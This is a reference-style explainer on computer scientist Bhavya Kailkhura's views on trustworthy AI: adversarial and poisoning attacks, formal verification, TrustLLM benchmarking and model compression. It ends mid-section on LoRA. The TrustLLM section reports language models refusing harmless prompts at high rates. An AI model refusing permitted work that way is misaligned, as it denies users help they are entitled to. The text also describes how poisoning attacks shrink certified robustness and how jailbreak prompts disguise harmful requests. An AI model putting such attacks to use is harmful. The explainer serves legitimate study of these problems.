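# Bhavya Kailkhura's views on trustworthy AI for science and national security

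## Who is Bhavya Kailkhura, and what risks does he see in AI?

Bhavya Kailkhura is a computer scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US Department of Energy (DOE) laboratory in California. He works on safe and trustworthy machine learning, which means finding out when a model will fail and building models that fail less often. For his doctorate at Syracuse University, finished in 2016, he studied an older form of the same problem, which is how to learn from data and make reliable decisions when some of the data is misleading, corrupted or deliberately deceptive. According to LLNL's undated profile *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, he came to the laboratory as an intern in 2015, returned as a postdoctoral researcher in 2016 and joined the permanent staff in 2018. He leads the "Safe and Responsible AI" subject area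 in LLNL's Data Science Institute and sits on the institute's council. His LLNL staff biography, *Bhavya Kailkhura*, lists research interests that include the safety and alignment of machine learning and the scientific use of large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt.

LLNL serves the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the DOE that looks after US nuclear weapons, and uses AI in work on deterrence, the weapons stockpile, new materials and fusion. Errors in this work do more harm than errors in most commercial uses of AI. LLNL's *Assured and robust…or bust* (2022) contrasts a model that shows people irrelevant advertisements with one that must recognize life-or-death risks to military personnel.

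### The terms he works with

LLNL calls such uses "high regret", meaning that a faulty decision can endanger people or carry a significant cost. In the slides for his 2023 talk, *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*, Kailkhura listed slow decisions alongside faulty ones and included wasted experimental resources and lost opportunities among the costs. The term therefore also covers a model that sends an expensive experiment in the wrong direction without hurting anyone. In his report on a project he led, Kailkhura gives the examples of automated threat recognition, asteroid detection and the security of critical infrastructure.

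A model for this sort of work must be robust, meaning that it keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs change, whether by accident or on purpose. Inputs change because the conditions in which people use a model seldom match the data it learned from, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. For example, a camera system trained on clear daylight pictures may have to work in fog. In the project report *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Kailkhura traced such shifts to two causes, deliberate perturbation and benign natural corruption, and wrote that models become highly unpredictable under either.

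The deliberate kind is usually an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that an attacker chooses so that the model gives a wrong output. In the standard example, which appears in TechTalks' *Adversarial machine learning* (2021), adding noise too faint to see makes a model classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Kailkhura's slides describe a physical version, in which LLNL staff shone a light projector at a coffee cup in view of a camera running YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. One pattern of light made the detector miss the cup, and another made it report scissors. The attackers needed no access to the detection system, so keeping a model secret would not be a sufficient defence. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but the slides give no success rate.

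Data poisoning happens earlier. The attacker tampers with the training data, and the model trained on it later misbehaves on unaltered inputs.

### Intentional and unintentional risks

Kailkhura makes his most general statement about risk in the undated profile. He argues that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more important to ask what new safety and security risks come with it, since "AI failures could behave in unfamiliar ways". Without work on the problem now, he adds, "we may be unprepared to manage their consequences". He words this cautiously and gives no probability, date or particular disaster. His argument is more about how unfamiliar the failures could be than about their scale. Engineers have procedures for the failures they know but would have none for a new kind.

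LLNL's writer paraphrases Kailkhura as dividing the risks into intentional and unintentional ones. Intentional risks come from adversaries who exploit an AI system, for instance through a cyberattack or data poisoning. Unintentional risks come from users who misunderstand how a system works or where it is likely to fail.

His own research includes an example of an intentional risk, a poisoning attack he published in 2021 with Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research and Akshay Mehra and Jihun Hamm of Tulane University. It targets randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most frequent answer. The defence is popular because it comes with a proof that, for a given input, no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. Researchers score it by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and provably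 still would under every perturbation of a stated kind and size.

The team altered the model's training data by amounts too small for a person to notice, and left the defence itself unchanged. According to the laboratory's news release, available in full as Datanami's *LLNL Researcher's Conference Papers Highlight Importance of Data Security to Machine Learning* (2021), earlier poisoning attacks had made models err on a small set of chosen targets. This one lowered the average certified accuracy of a whole class of images, in several cases to zero, even though the victim had used state-of-the-art training methods.

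Kailkhura concluded from the result that robustness researchers had worked only on better models and training algorithms and had missed the most important piece, the quality of the training data. He said that if an adversary could do this, the gains of several years in guaranteed robustness "would be useless". That claim is stronger than the experiment supports. The attack removed the guarantee for only one class at a time, and only in some cases, and it requires access to the training data. The earlier gains keep much of their value where a laboratory controls its data from collection to training. The team's own conclusion was milder, that careful data curation is crucial. The release also mentions facial recognition fraud and drone crashes, which a poisoner might try to cause, but the team tested neither.

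The profile contains no example from Kailkhura of the unintentional kind. An event in early 2025 can illustrate it, though he does not make the connection himself. LLNL (2025) reported in its data science newsletter that more than 1,400 DOE scientists at nine national laboratories, over 300 of them from Livermore, had spent a session trying advanced AI models on research problems. Brian Spears, who directs the laboratory's AI Innovation Incubator, wanted staff to learn what they could do with the models and "what they can't yet do with them". Nobody reported an accident, so the session is evidence of a precaution, not of harm. But its organizers evidently thought that skilled scientists did not yet know where these systems fail, which is the gap in knowledge Kailkhura has in mind.

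The profile's division of risks between attackers and users does not cover everything Kailkhura has worked on. The project report pairs attackers with natural causes, namely noise, wear and weather. A slowly degrading sensor does not fit well into either of the profile's categories, since no one attacked it and its user may have understood the model perfectly. One could connect the two accounts by arguing that a user who does not know what a model learned from will not notice when conditions have drifted away from it, but Kailkhura does not make that link in either place.

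The scheme also has no obvious place for a system that pursues aims its makers never intended, a worry that takes up much of the wider literature on AI safety. This is weak evidence about his views, since the scheme comes from a three-sentence paraphrase in a staff profile, not a complete theory of risk. His biography lists alignment among his interests, and LLNL describes his team as working on methods to align models with scientific and security objectives.

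### What he hopes AI will do for science

Kailkhura is optimistic about AI. In the profile, he expects a new way of combining AI and science to "unlock the next era of innovation and discovery", with AI built into scientists' everyday methods. In a 2024 feature on language models, LLNL quoted him as saying that every major breakthrough has both positive and negative impacts, and that he was "pretty confident" that researchers would improve powerful models and use them to solve key scientific challenges. He also wanted the field to "move quickly", but it is unclear whether he meant with safety work, scientific applications or both.

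Many laboratory scientists express broad hopes like these. Kailkhura gave a more specific one in the 2021 release, when discussing a second paper, on measuring how much each piece of training data is worth. Labelling data is expensive because it takes an expert's time. He asked whether a model could pick out the samples most worth showing to a scientist, and how an experimenter should choose the samples that best represent the phenomenon under study.

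One principled answer uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. To value one training example, a researcher measures how much it adds to every possible combination of the other examples and takes a weighted average. With *n* examples, there are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> such combinations for each example, and the plain version requires training a model again for each combination. With only 31 examples, that is more than a billion combinations per example. Kailkhura and his co-authors therefore replaced the original model with a K-nearest-neighbour classifier, a much simpler model that labels a new item according to the known items most similar to it. Calculating Shapley values for this classifier takes far less computation.

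They tried the approach on five tasks, including finding wrong labels and deciding which data to acquire next. It was the most efficient of the methods they compared and the best overall, ahead of the usual shortcut of leaving out one example at a time and seeing what changes. The work is also relevant to his security worries about data poisoning. Kailkhura said that because people cannot see the distortions in poisoned data, it may take an algorithm to tell clean data from tampered data, and that such an algorithm was one of the long-term aims of this research.

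### The public record

About ten short documents record Kailkhura's views, and his employer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), issued most of them. In a 2021 news item, LLNL named him as one of four scientists behind its papers at a large AI conference. LLNL's *Conference papers highlight importance of data security to machine learning* summarizes the release that Datanami reposted, and its text matches. In November 2023, LLNL announced that IEEE, the engineers' professional body, had made him a senior member. The announcement quotes him mentioning President Biden's executive order on AI (LLNL, 2023).

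| Date | Document | Whose words | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | LLNL news item | The laboratory's | Conference papers on machine learning |
| May 2021 | LLNL release, in Datanami | Long quotations from him | Data poisoning, value of data |
| Undated; latest work listed is from March 2022 | Project report by Kailkhura | His, on behalf of a team | Distribution shift, provable robustness |
| 2023 | Talk slides by Kailkhura | His | Brittle models, testing, verification |
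| November 2023 | LLNL newsletter | One quotation | Dependable AI |
| 2024 | LLNL feature | Several short quotations | Trust in language models |
| March 2025 | LLNL newsletter | One quotation | Side effects of fine-tuning |
| Undated | LLNL profile | Quotations and paraphrase | Risks and hopes |

The profile is probably one of the later items, because in it LLNL calls him a member of the Data Science Institute's council, while LLNL's *Welcome new DSI team members* (April 2024) lists the council without him. The staff biography includes an award from March 2025, so it dates from that month or later.

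Web and news searches found no recorded talks, interviews or other statements by Kailkhura from 2026. His last dated quotation is the one from March 2025, about methods of adjusting language models that may leave unwanted behaviour in place. His research continued after that. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with eight co-authors, presented a language model that reasons by running the same internal block repeatedly instead of writing out more text. This is a technical result, not a safe basis for inferring his views on AI risk.

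A quotation in an employer's newsletter is good evidence that a person was willing to see those words in print at the time, but weaker evidence of what matters most to that person, because someone else chose the occasion and the subject. The first item in the November 2023 newsletter, for example, is about the executive order and LLNL's help with the DOE's response to it, and the editors cite Kailkhura there as an example of the laboratory's expertise. His remark, further down, describes LLNL's work as in line with the order, and the editors have inserted the president's name in square brackets. The remark shows that he was happy to associate his work with the order, but almost nothing about whether he thought it was good policy.

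The slides are closer to his own voice, since he chose their content and order. They carry the standard notice that authors' views are not necessarily those of the laboratory or the government, which is a reason not to treat his opinions as LLNL policy. On one slide he asks whether certified machine learning is "Yet Another AI Snake Oil?", but without the tone of the talk, readers can't tell how seriously he meant the question.

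Kailkhura's research record is better evidence of his concerns than any single quotation. His thesis, the 2021 attack and a 2018 book he co-wrote on drawing conclusions from unreliable sources all dealt with deceptive data, and poisoning comes up again in the profile. A press officer is unlikely to have invented a concern that has lasted through a decade of technical work. His views on some other matters, such as the military use of AI or the speed at which companies develop it, are not on record. He has no comparable body of work on these, and an employee would be unlikely to voice doubts about either in the laboratory's newsletter.

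## Why does he say testing is not enough, and what can formal verification guarantee?

In his 2023 talk, Kailkhura argued that ordinary testing cannot make AI safe enough for high-regret work. His slides describe existing models as brittle, and he said no test set can cover every input that attackers or natural conditions will produce. Most proposed defences did not last. He therefore argued that high-regret applications need formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set.

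### The case against testing

There is plenty of evidence that AI models are brittle. Besides the light-projector demonstration, the slides mention attacks on image, text and graph models. Kailkhura and three LLNL colleagues later studied the problem in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The best classifiers got nearly all the unaltered pictures right, but barely 70% when an attacker could alter them slightly.

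Engineers usually validate a model by testing it on data it wasn't trained on. The score predicts how well the model will do on more inputs of the same kind. Kailkhura says this practice gives a "false sense of security", because an attacker will choose inputs of a different kind, and they may also occur naturally. A larger test set would not solve this. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and even if an attacker could only raise or lower each number by one step, one picture would have 2<sup>3072</sup> variants, far too many to test.

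Heuristic defences seem to work in experiments but come without a proof. He wrote that almost all of them were "broken" soon after they were proposed. He cited a paper by Athalye and colleagues, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports successful attacks on seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. The usual attack follows the gradient, a calculation of which small changes to the input would raise the model's error fastest. Some defences had only made the gradient useless to an attacker. The inputs that fooled the model still existed, and a different kind of search could find them.

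Seven out of nine is a poor record, but it comes from one conference in one year, and at least one heuristic has lasted. Adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed inputs so that it learns to resist them, dates back to 2014, and the most robust CIFAR-10 models of 2024 still relied on it.

These premises show that a good test score is not enough, but a proof may not be enough either, since it also covers only the inputs that someone thought to specify. Kailkhura partly concedes this when he asks whether networks can resist "certain known unknown attacks" and promises protection against any shift "that can be modelled". His employer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, claims more broadly on its research page that lasting acceptance of machine learning requires systems with rigorous guarantees of robustness, fairness and privacy. The proofs in the talk concern only robustness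 and a few safety rules.

### How linear relaxation proves a bound

A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, and the non-linear ones make it hard to prove anything about the whole network. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Calculating the exact range of a large network's output is usually intractable. Linear relaxation, described as the "magic sauce" in Kailkhura's slides, bounds each non-linear operation between two straight lines, then combines the lines into a lower and an upper bound on the output. Because the output for any permitted input must fall within those bounds, a safe lower bound proves that the network's output is safe for every permitted input.

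A network with two inputs is enough to show the method. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and let the output be

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the system is safe as long as y stays above some threshold.

The crudest approach, interval arithmetic, tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 3, so the first ReLU is at least 1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second ReLU is at most 1. Subtracting gives y ≥ 0. The bound is correct but too low, because the two worst cases cannot happen together. The sum is 1 only when both inputs are 0.5, while the difference is 1 only when x₁ is 1.5 and x₂ is 0.5.

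Linear relaxation keeps track of how each term depends on the inputs. In the method of *Fast and Complete* (2020), a ReLU needs no approximation if its input cannot change sign. Here x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so the first ReLU simply equals x₁ + x₂. The second is "unstable", since its input can have either sign. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. Therefore

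y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.5, which gives y ≥ 0.5.

The true minimum is 1. If the threshold is 0.25, relaxation proves the system safe and interval arithmetic does not. If the threshold is 0.75, neither method can prove the system safe, although it is. A verifier can then split the problem into two cases. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU equals x₁ − x₂, so y = 2x₂, which is at least 1. When x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU is zero, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 1. Since y exceeds 0.75 in both cases, the system is proved safe.

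So a bound that falls short is not evidence that the system is unsafe. To show that, a verifier must find an actual input that breaks the rule. With a threshold of 1.2, for example, the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 breaks it, because y is then only 1. Splitting can also require a lot of computation, since each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, and twenty of them can produce over a million.

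### What the method has certified

Researchers used to derive such bounds by hand for each type of network. Kailkhura and eight co-authors automated the work in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020). Their software library, auto_LiRPA, works backward from the output, expressing it in terms of earlier quantities until only the inputs remain. Engineers can use the library to check finished models and also to build robust ones, by training a network to improve its bounds.

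This second use matters because the method can often prove almost nothing about a network trained in the ordinary way. One text model, an LSTM, judged 84.9% of test sentences correctly after ordinary training, but the team could certify fewer than 1% of them against replacing a single word with a synonym. After training on the bounds, the team could certify 76.6% against up to six replacements, though ordinary accuracy fell to 79.4%.

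Kailkhura's slides give certified accuracies of about 32% on CIFAR-10 and 13% to 16%, depending on the type of network, on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The numbers match those of Xu and colleagues, but the slides mislabel the second result, which comes from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced collection with 200 classes. On a version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, their certified accuracy was below 9%. The table gives their results for one network design, WideResNet, with error rates converted to accuracies.

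| Pictures | Classes | Largest change to each colour value | Correct, unaltered | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 pixels | 10 | 8/255 | 46.1% | 35.6% | 32.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 64×64 | 200 | 1/255 | 27.8% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| ImageNet reduced to 64×64 | 1,000 | 1/255 | 16.2% | 10.3% | 8.7% |

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is about 3% of the range and 1/255 is the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

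An attack may miss some failures, and a proof may fail to certify a picture that is actually safe. The true share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change therefore lies between the last two columns. On CIFAR-10 the gap is under four percentage points, so for this network a good attack would have given nearly the same estimate as the proof. The drawback of certification is clearer on unaltered pictures, where the certified network got fewer than half right. For comparison, a program that answered "cat" to everything would have a certified accuracy of 10%, since no change to a picture would alter its answer.

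The slides contain another mistake, which makes the method look worse than it is. A table of certified accuracy lists 23.4% for the LSTM and 22.6% for a Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, but these are error rates. Xu and colleagues reported certified accuracies of 76.6% and 77.4% on a task with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%. Since the earlier mistake made the results look better, haste is a more likely explanation for the two than an attempt to oversell the method.

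α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines the auto_LiRPA library with case splitting, won the 2022 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Kailkhura presented the win as evidence of real-world impact, though he claims on his slide only that the verifier "is built upon" the library. Huan Zhang, a co-author of the library who is now at the University of Illinois, leads the team. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported the team's fourth consecutive victory.

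According to the slides, α,β-CROWN did best in 2022 on two aviation problems, avoiding collisions and returning an aircraft to its formation. These problems show the value of verification better than images do, because an engineer can state a safety rule without starting from individual test examples. A collision-avoidance network takes a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed, and the rule can cover whole ranges of them.

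Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams, 16 main benchmarks and nine additional ones. Eleven teams entered the next year and α,β-CROWN came first again, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still write that neural network verification "remains an open problem". A verifier can win while leaving questions undecided, because the organizers award ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, give nothing for running out of time, and deduct 150 for a wrong answer.

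### How much "foolproof" promises

Kailkhura treats "foolproof" and "certified" as the same thing. In the 2021 release that Datanami carried, he described a foolproof system as one where, even if an adversary knows all about it, "there is nothing they can do". A certificate guarantees much less. On CIFAR-10, it covers changes of up to 8/255 to each colour value. The proof does not cover larger changes or rotations of the picture unless someone has modelled those as well.

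Kailkhura's slides list geometric changes and simple natural shifts among the things his group can model. He also claims foolproof protection against "complex natural shifts" and shifts in scientific data, but gives no figures. He is more careful in his project report, where he calls the models "foolproof to intentional perturbations" but only "robust to natural corruption".

The talk's boldest example is a guarantee that a self-driving car "will always stop on a stop sign". These methods can't prove that, because nobody has a mathematical description of every possible view of a stop sign. An engineer could prove that small changes to the pixels of one photograph will not alter the model's answer. That is useful against one type of attack, but a car will encounter signs that are not in the photographs used in the proofs.

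A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. Researchers can check the answer against a known label on a test set, but inputs in actual use have no labels. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) mentions an attack by other researchers that makes a large change to an input so that the robust classifier gives it the wrong label and certifies that label.

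Their own attack, the poisoning attack from the 2021 conference, weakens guarantees at an earlier stage. Under randomized smoothing, the size of change that an input provably withstands is called its certified radius. The formula is

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(p<sub>B</sub>)],

where σ is the strength of the added noise, p<sub>A</sub> is the share of noisy copies that receive the most frequent answer and p<sub>B</sub> is the share that receive the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and a split of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.32. If poisoned training data makes the model less sure of itself and the split becomes 80% to 20%, the radius drops to 0.21, a loss of about a third.

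The attack had effects of about this size, cutting the average radius for a whole class by more than 30%. This is consistent with the laboratory's statement that certified accuracy fell to zero in several cases. In the example, the model was guaranteed to withstand any change of size 0.25 before the poisoning, but not afterwards. If the same happened to every picture in the class, certified accuracy at that size would fall from 100% to zero.

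The attack can weaken what is provable about a model, but the certificates for the poisoned model are still valid. Robust training also resisted older poisoning attacks well. One of them cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4%, but lowered the accuracy of robustly trained models by less than five points. To get past robust training, Mehra and colleagues had to search for changes to the data that would give the victim's trained model a smaller certified radius. They left the labels correct, so a laboratory that checked only for mislabelled data would not catch the attack.

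Even a valid proof can differ slightly from what a computer does. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but hardware rounds numbers, so an output very close to a threshold can end up on the wrong side. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance for this, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026, though they acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the details of the computation.

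### Adversarial training and the 90% ceiling

In a 2024 study, Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power could solve the CIFAR-10 problem without proofs, using adversarial training. For each training picture, the procedure starts from a randomly altered copy. In each of ten rounds, it shifts every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the model's error and pulls back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original. The model then learns from the result. A training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

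The team trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and training data:

L = A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup> + E.

Here L is the error measure, N the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The team estimated the other letters, which are constants, and let B and E depend on the quality of the pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains however large N and D become.

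They used this law to train a model that reached 74% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The previous best was about 71%. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory notes that researchers can also use the laws to find the most robust model for a given budget. But the 74% is the kind of test result Kailkhura had warned about, since a different attack might fool the model more often. It is not comparable with the 32% certified accuracy in his slides, which came from different networks and counts only pictures with a proof.

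The equation also predicted that robustness would level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. To find out why there was a ceiling, the team ran a small study in which people classified the altered pictures that had fooled the best model. They estimated that people would also be right only about 90% of the time. In roughly one picture in ten, the attack had changed what the picture appeared to show, so people no longer agreed with the original label, such as "horse".

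This finding complicates certification as well as testing. A certified accuracy of 100% at 8/255 would be a defect, because the model would have to keep answering "horse" when people could no longer see one. A proof is useful only if it proves the right property, and the standard property is wrong for about a tenth of the pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that produce only pictures that still fit their labels. For a proof, someone would have to define that condition mathematically, even though it depends on human judgement.

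### Proofs about ordinary software

Ordinary software is easier to specify. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's language model, Claude, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

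These proofs have limits too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 points at which test programs call the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs finish normally without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Unlike "recognizes a horse," "does not crash" has an exact meaning for every input. The proofs also apply to code, not to what a neural network has learned. An engineer could prove that an image classifier's software will never crash, and the classifier could still mistake a panda for a gibbon.

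## What does he say about trusting large language models?

Most of Kailkhura's comments on large language models come from a feature that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published in August 2024 about two papers he co-wrote. His main point was that no single score shows that a model is trustworthy. "You have to look at how the model performs in all the metrics," he said. He also said that such models were becoming more important to the nuclear weapons laboratory's national security applications, "which is why our AI safety research is critical". He did not name any applications or set a standard for models to meet.

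### How TrustLLM tests a model

In the first paper, *TrustLLM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced a set of language model tests of the same name. They reviewed about 500 papers and settled on eight dimensions of trustworthiness: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They tested 16 models on the first six and left out the last two because those were too difficult to benchmark, so the laboratory's feature is wrong to say the models were tested on all eight. Kailkhura is one of 67 authors and is not among the 14 marked as major contributors, so the paper is better evidence of the views he endorses than of ideas he developed.

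"All the metrics" also has no agreed meaning. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) collected 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness from the research literature.

TrustLLM draws on 30 datasets, typically sampling a few hundred questions from each. When a question has a fixed set of answers, a script searches the model's reply for the right keyword. To judge open-ended replies, the team used ChatGPT or GPT-4 for some tasks and a smaller trained classifier to detect refusals. The score is often the share of requests the model refuses, and a model should refuse most requests for help with a crime and hardly any harmless ones.

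The team's summary chart ranks the models task by task and has no overall pass mark. LLNL's statement that none of them was "truly trustworthy" is the laboratory's interpretation of the results, and a fair one, since even the leading models did badly on at least one task. GPT-4 came first on several tasks, but its salary predictions for imaginary people varied with their sex.

### Why one score can mislead

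The best-known result is that GPT-4, the top model at recognizing stereotypes, was right only 65% of the time. The task was to label a passage as a stereotype, the opposite of one, or unrelated, so guessing would score about 33%, and a wrong label doesn't mean the model was biased. Some of the official labels are also debatable. One passage counts as a stereotype because it describes a grateful Somali refugee. When the team instead asked models whether they agreed with stereotyped sentences, GPT-4 agreed with fewer than 2%. Meta's Llama2-13b agreed with even fewer but labelled only 43% of the passages correctly, so a model can be good at avoiding endorsing stereotypes while being poor at recognizing them.

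Refusals show the same problem. The team measured excessive caution with 200 harmless prompts from a test called XSTest, such as a request for the phone number of the German police. They measured safety with 1,300 "jailbreak" prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's training. The table compares both results for six of the models.

| Model | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
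|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13b | 95.9% | 55.0% |
| Llama2-7b | 94.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 | 91.4% | 8.5% |
| WizardLM-13b | 86.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7b | 59.0% | 46.0% |
| Vicuna-33b | 58.5% | 3.5% |

The Llama models look best on the jailbreak test alone, but a program that refused every prompt would score higher. (The paper's text gives 57% for Llama2-7b's refusals of harmless prompts, but its results table gives 49%.) Sun and colleagues concluded that more cautious models resist misuse better and that current models could not balance resisting misuse with answering harmless prompts. Their figures only partly support this, because GPT-4 and WizardLM did well on both tests and Mistral did badly on both.

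In the salary test, the team described people who differed in sex, race and other attributes, asked each model to predict their pay, and checked statistically whether the predictions depended on sex or race. Oasst-12b, an open model, did best. But it also picked the right emotion for characters in short stories only about 10% of the time, when guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that its fairness might come from predictions little better than random guesses. Random predictions would be perfectly fair by this measure, which is a good argument for Kailkhura's rule.

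The scores are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced all 16. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page now has results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, so it is no longer much use for telling good models apart. That suggests real progress on these prompts, but the test has only 450 items, some of them genuinely unsafe, so it covers few of the ways a harmless request can sound dangerous. *OR-Bench* is broader, with 80,000 automatically generated prompts meant to provoke needless refusals. Neither test can replace a current evaluation on all six dimensions.

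### What compression does to trustworthiness

The feature's second paper, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), is about model compression, which means reducing the memory or computation a model needs. Cutting a model from 13 billion to 7 billion parameters, for example, can halve its response time. The paper compares two ways of compressing a model without building a smaller one from scratch.

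Quantization stores each of the model's weights less precisely. A weight typically takes 16 bits, which allow 65,536 values, while 4 bits allow 16 values and 3 bits only 8. A model with 13 billion weights needs about 26 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits and about 6.5 at 4 bits. Pruning instead sets some weights to zero, ideally those that matter least, so the computer can skip them.

The model page for *Decoding Compressed Trust* lists three models of 13 billion parameters: Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna. The team compressed them with two quantization methods and three pruning methods, then scored the results on eight dimensions of trustworthiness. According to the paper, a model quantized to 4 bits remained as trustworthy as the original, while pruning half the weights significantly reduced trustworthiness. The 4-bit quantization did better even though it saves more memory, three-quarters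 compared with at most half for the pruning.

Quantizing models to 3 bits significantly reduced their trustworthiness. Moderate quantization unexpectedly improved some scores, including those for ethics and fairness. LLNL adds that some compressed models did better on both but worse on privacy, so an average score could hide an important loss.

The most important finding for Kailkhura's argument is that ordinary performance tests did not reveal the damage. An engineer who checked only that a compressed model still answered questions well could unknowingly deploy a less trustworthy model. In the feature, though, Kailkhura's colleague and co-author James Diffenderfer, rather than Kailkhura himself, discussed the compression results. He said the team wanted to know how far they could compress a model before its behaviour became less useful.

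Other researchers have found a similar contrast. Xu et al. (2024), a different team from the one behind the auto_LiRPA verification library, reported that quantization mostly leaves a model's bias unchanged, while pruned models deteriorate quickly. *Decomposed Trust*, a later paper, examines another kind of compression, low-rank factorization, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of smaller ones. Factorization generally improved resistance to adversarial attacks, but it reduced fairness and made models worse at protecting personal details mentioned in conversation.

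*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) examines shortening the written reasoning that newer models produce before they answer. This typically made at least one aspect of trustworthiness worse, depending on the model and the method. One method stayed close to the original on all three aspects measured, so the harm is avoidable. Both studies support testing each compressed model on several aspects of trustworthiness, because nobody can yet predict which will get worse.

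### Compact and robust models in the 2023 talk

A year earlier, Kailkhura had been more enthusiastic about pruning. In the 2023 talk, he announced the "first positive result" on networks that are compact, accurate and robust, which he called CARDs. He and Diffenderfer started with random weights, searched for a good subset to keep, and reduced each weight in it to a single bit, instead of repeatedly adjusting the weights as engineers normally do. A standard weight in such networks takes 32 bits, so this cuts memory use by a factor of about 32. According to the slides, it also cuts computation by a factor of about 58.

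His main example was a system that identifies Army tactical vehicles from radio signals. The compact version was about 500 times smaller and 50 times faster than the original. It also worked better with noisy signals, a large gain for equipment used in the field. According to the slides, it performed as well at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, where the noise is as strong as the signal, as the original did at 20 decibels, where the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise.

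The talk and the compression study seem to disagree about pruning, but they cover different methods and measures. In the talk's method, choosing which weights to keep is how the network learns its task. The pruning methods in the later study remove weights from a language model that has already learned, and whatever those weights contributed is lost. A radio classifier has to withstand noise but, unlike a language model, doesn't have to keep information private or refuse harmful requests. Kailkhura said that his tools also applied to text, but he listed efficient language models under ongoing work. The 2024 results are a good reason not to extend the talk's claim to those models.

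### Fine-tuning that leaves bias in place

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialized dataset, often to correct bad behaviour. In March 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) reported that a paper Kailkhura co-wrote, "Low-rank Finetuning for LLMs is Inherently Unfair", had won the best paper award at a workshop of the AAAI conference. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (Das, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version by the same six authors with a milder title, examined low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune models with less computing power.

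Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a correction to add to them. If W₀ is a table of original weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted table is

W′ = W₀ + BA,

where B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

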